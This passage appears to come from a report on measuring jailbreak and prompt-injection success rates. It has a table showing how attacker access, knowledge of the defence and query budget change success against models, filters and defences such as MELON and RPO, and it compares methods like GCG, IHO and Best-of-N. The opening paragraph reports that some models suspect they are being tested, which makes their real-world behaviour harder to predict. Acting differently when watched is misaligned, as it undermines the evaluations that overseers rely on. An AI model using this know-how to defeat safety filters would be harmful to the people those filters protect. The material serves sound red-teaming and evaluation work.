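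Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. Anthropic found that its November 2026 models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The company says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that suspects a test may be more careful with an injected email, which would make the measured ASR too low.

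### When more access doesn't bring more success

The table lists the comparisons. Success rates in different groups of rows aren't comparable because the goals, judges and targets differ. A dash marks a detail missing from the reported comparison.

| Target | Access | Knowledge of the defence | Budget | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B agent with MELON | No feedback | None | One fixed template | 23% of scenarios |
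| The same | Text-only | None | Up to 800 queries | 76% |
| The same | Text-only | Paper and code | Up to 800 queries | 95% |
| Qwen3-14B with two detectors | No feedback | None | 40 attempts per request | 0% of requests |
| The same | Surrogate, plus some component checks | General design | 15 GPU-hours, then 40 attempts | 33% |
| The same | Which component blocked each query | General design | 507 GPU-hours, then 40 attempts | 71% |
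| Three frontier models, 21 scenarios | No feedback | – | First round only | 0–1% of runs |
| The same | Text-only | – | 15 rounds | 8.3–19.0% |
| GPT-5.4 in a chat | No feedback | – | One prompt | 2.7% of prompts |
| The same | Text-only | – | About five prompts | 24.7% of conversations |
| Model defended by RPO | White-box | – | – | 96% of behaviours |
| The same | Score access | Methods section of its paper | – | 98% |
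| Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training | White-box (GCG) | None | 512 replies per behaviour | 10% of behaviours |
| The same | Text-only (IHO) | None | 512 replies per behaviour | 55% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash with a content filter | Attacker trained on a surrogate | None | 128 attempts per behaviour | 92.5% of behaviours |
| The same | Attacker trained on the target | None | 128 attempts per behaviour | 85.0% |
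| Deployed misuse detectors | Yes/no | – | Hundreds of thousands of queries | Succeeded; no comparable rate |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Repeated injections | – | 1, 10 and 100 attempts | 4.7%, 33.6%, 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | Repeated injections | – | 1 and 200 attempts | 17.8%, 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Repeated injections | – | 1 and 15 attempts | 0.2%, 2.0% |

In the first four groups, attackers who saw or knew more succeeded more often. In the next three pairs, they succeeded less often. Against RPO, the defence that adds an optimised prompt, an attacker with gradients had a success rate two percentage points lower than one with probabilities and a judge's scores. The two attackers used different methods and probably different amounts of computation, so this difference is too small to rank them.

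Limbach and colleagues' results are a stronger counterexample. They allowed GCG and several gradient-free attacks the same 512 replies per behaviour. GCG succeeded on 10% of behaviours against Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training and 2% against the version with continuous adversarial training. IHO succeeded on 55% and 57%, respectively, without access to the weights.

The advantage of using gradients depends on the target model. Best-of-N, a crude method that tries random changes to a request without learning from the results, succeeded on 73% of behaviours on ordinary Llama-3-8B, compared with 53% for the gradient-based GCG. On Qwen2.5-7B, GCG succeeded on 85% and Best-of-N on 50%.

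In principle, extra access can't hurt. An attacker with the weights can ignore them and run the best text-only attack. Write B(A) for the highest ASR that any method could achieve with access A and a given budget. If access A′ includes everything in A, then

B(A′) ≥ B(A)

The published figures come from particular methods, so they are only lower bounds on B. When a white-box attack has a lower ASR than a text-only attack, its method made poor use of the access. GCG optimizes the likelihood of a compliant opening, while IHO learns from scores for the whole reply. A tester with white-box access should therefore run text-only attacks too.

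The same reasoning applies to feedback. In *AutoDojo*'s experiment with PIGuard, one attacker did slightly worse when it had the filter's scores. It could have ignored them, but its method had no way to decide when to do so.

For GLM-5.3-Flash, access mattered less than the choice of attacker. The versions of IHO trained on a surrogate and on GLM itself both broke far more behaviours than the other attackers tested. Jailbreak-R1 broke 22.5% of behaviours, and the untrained model that IHO started from broke 27.5%. A tester who had run only those two would have estimated an attack success rate below 30%, and better access to GLM would not necessarily have corrected that underestimate.
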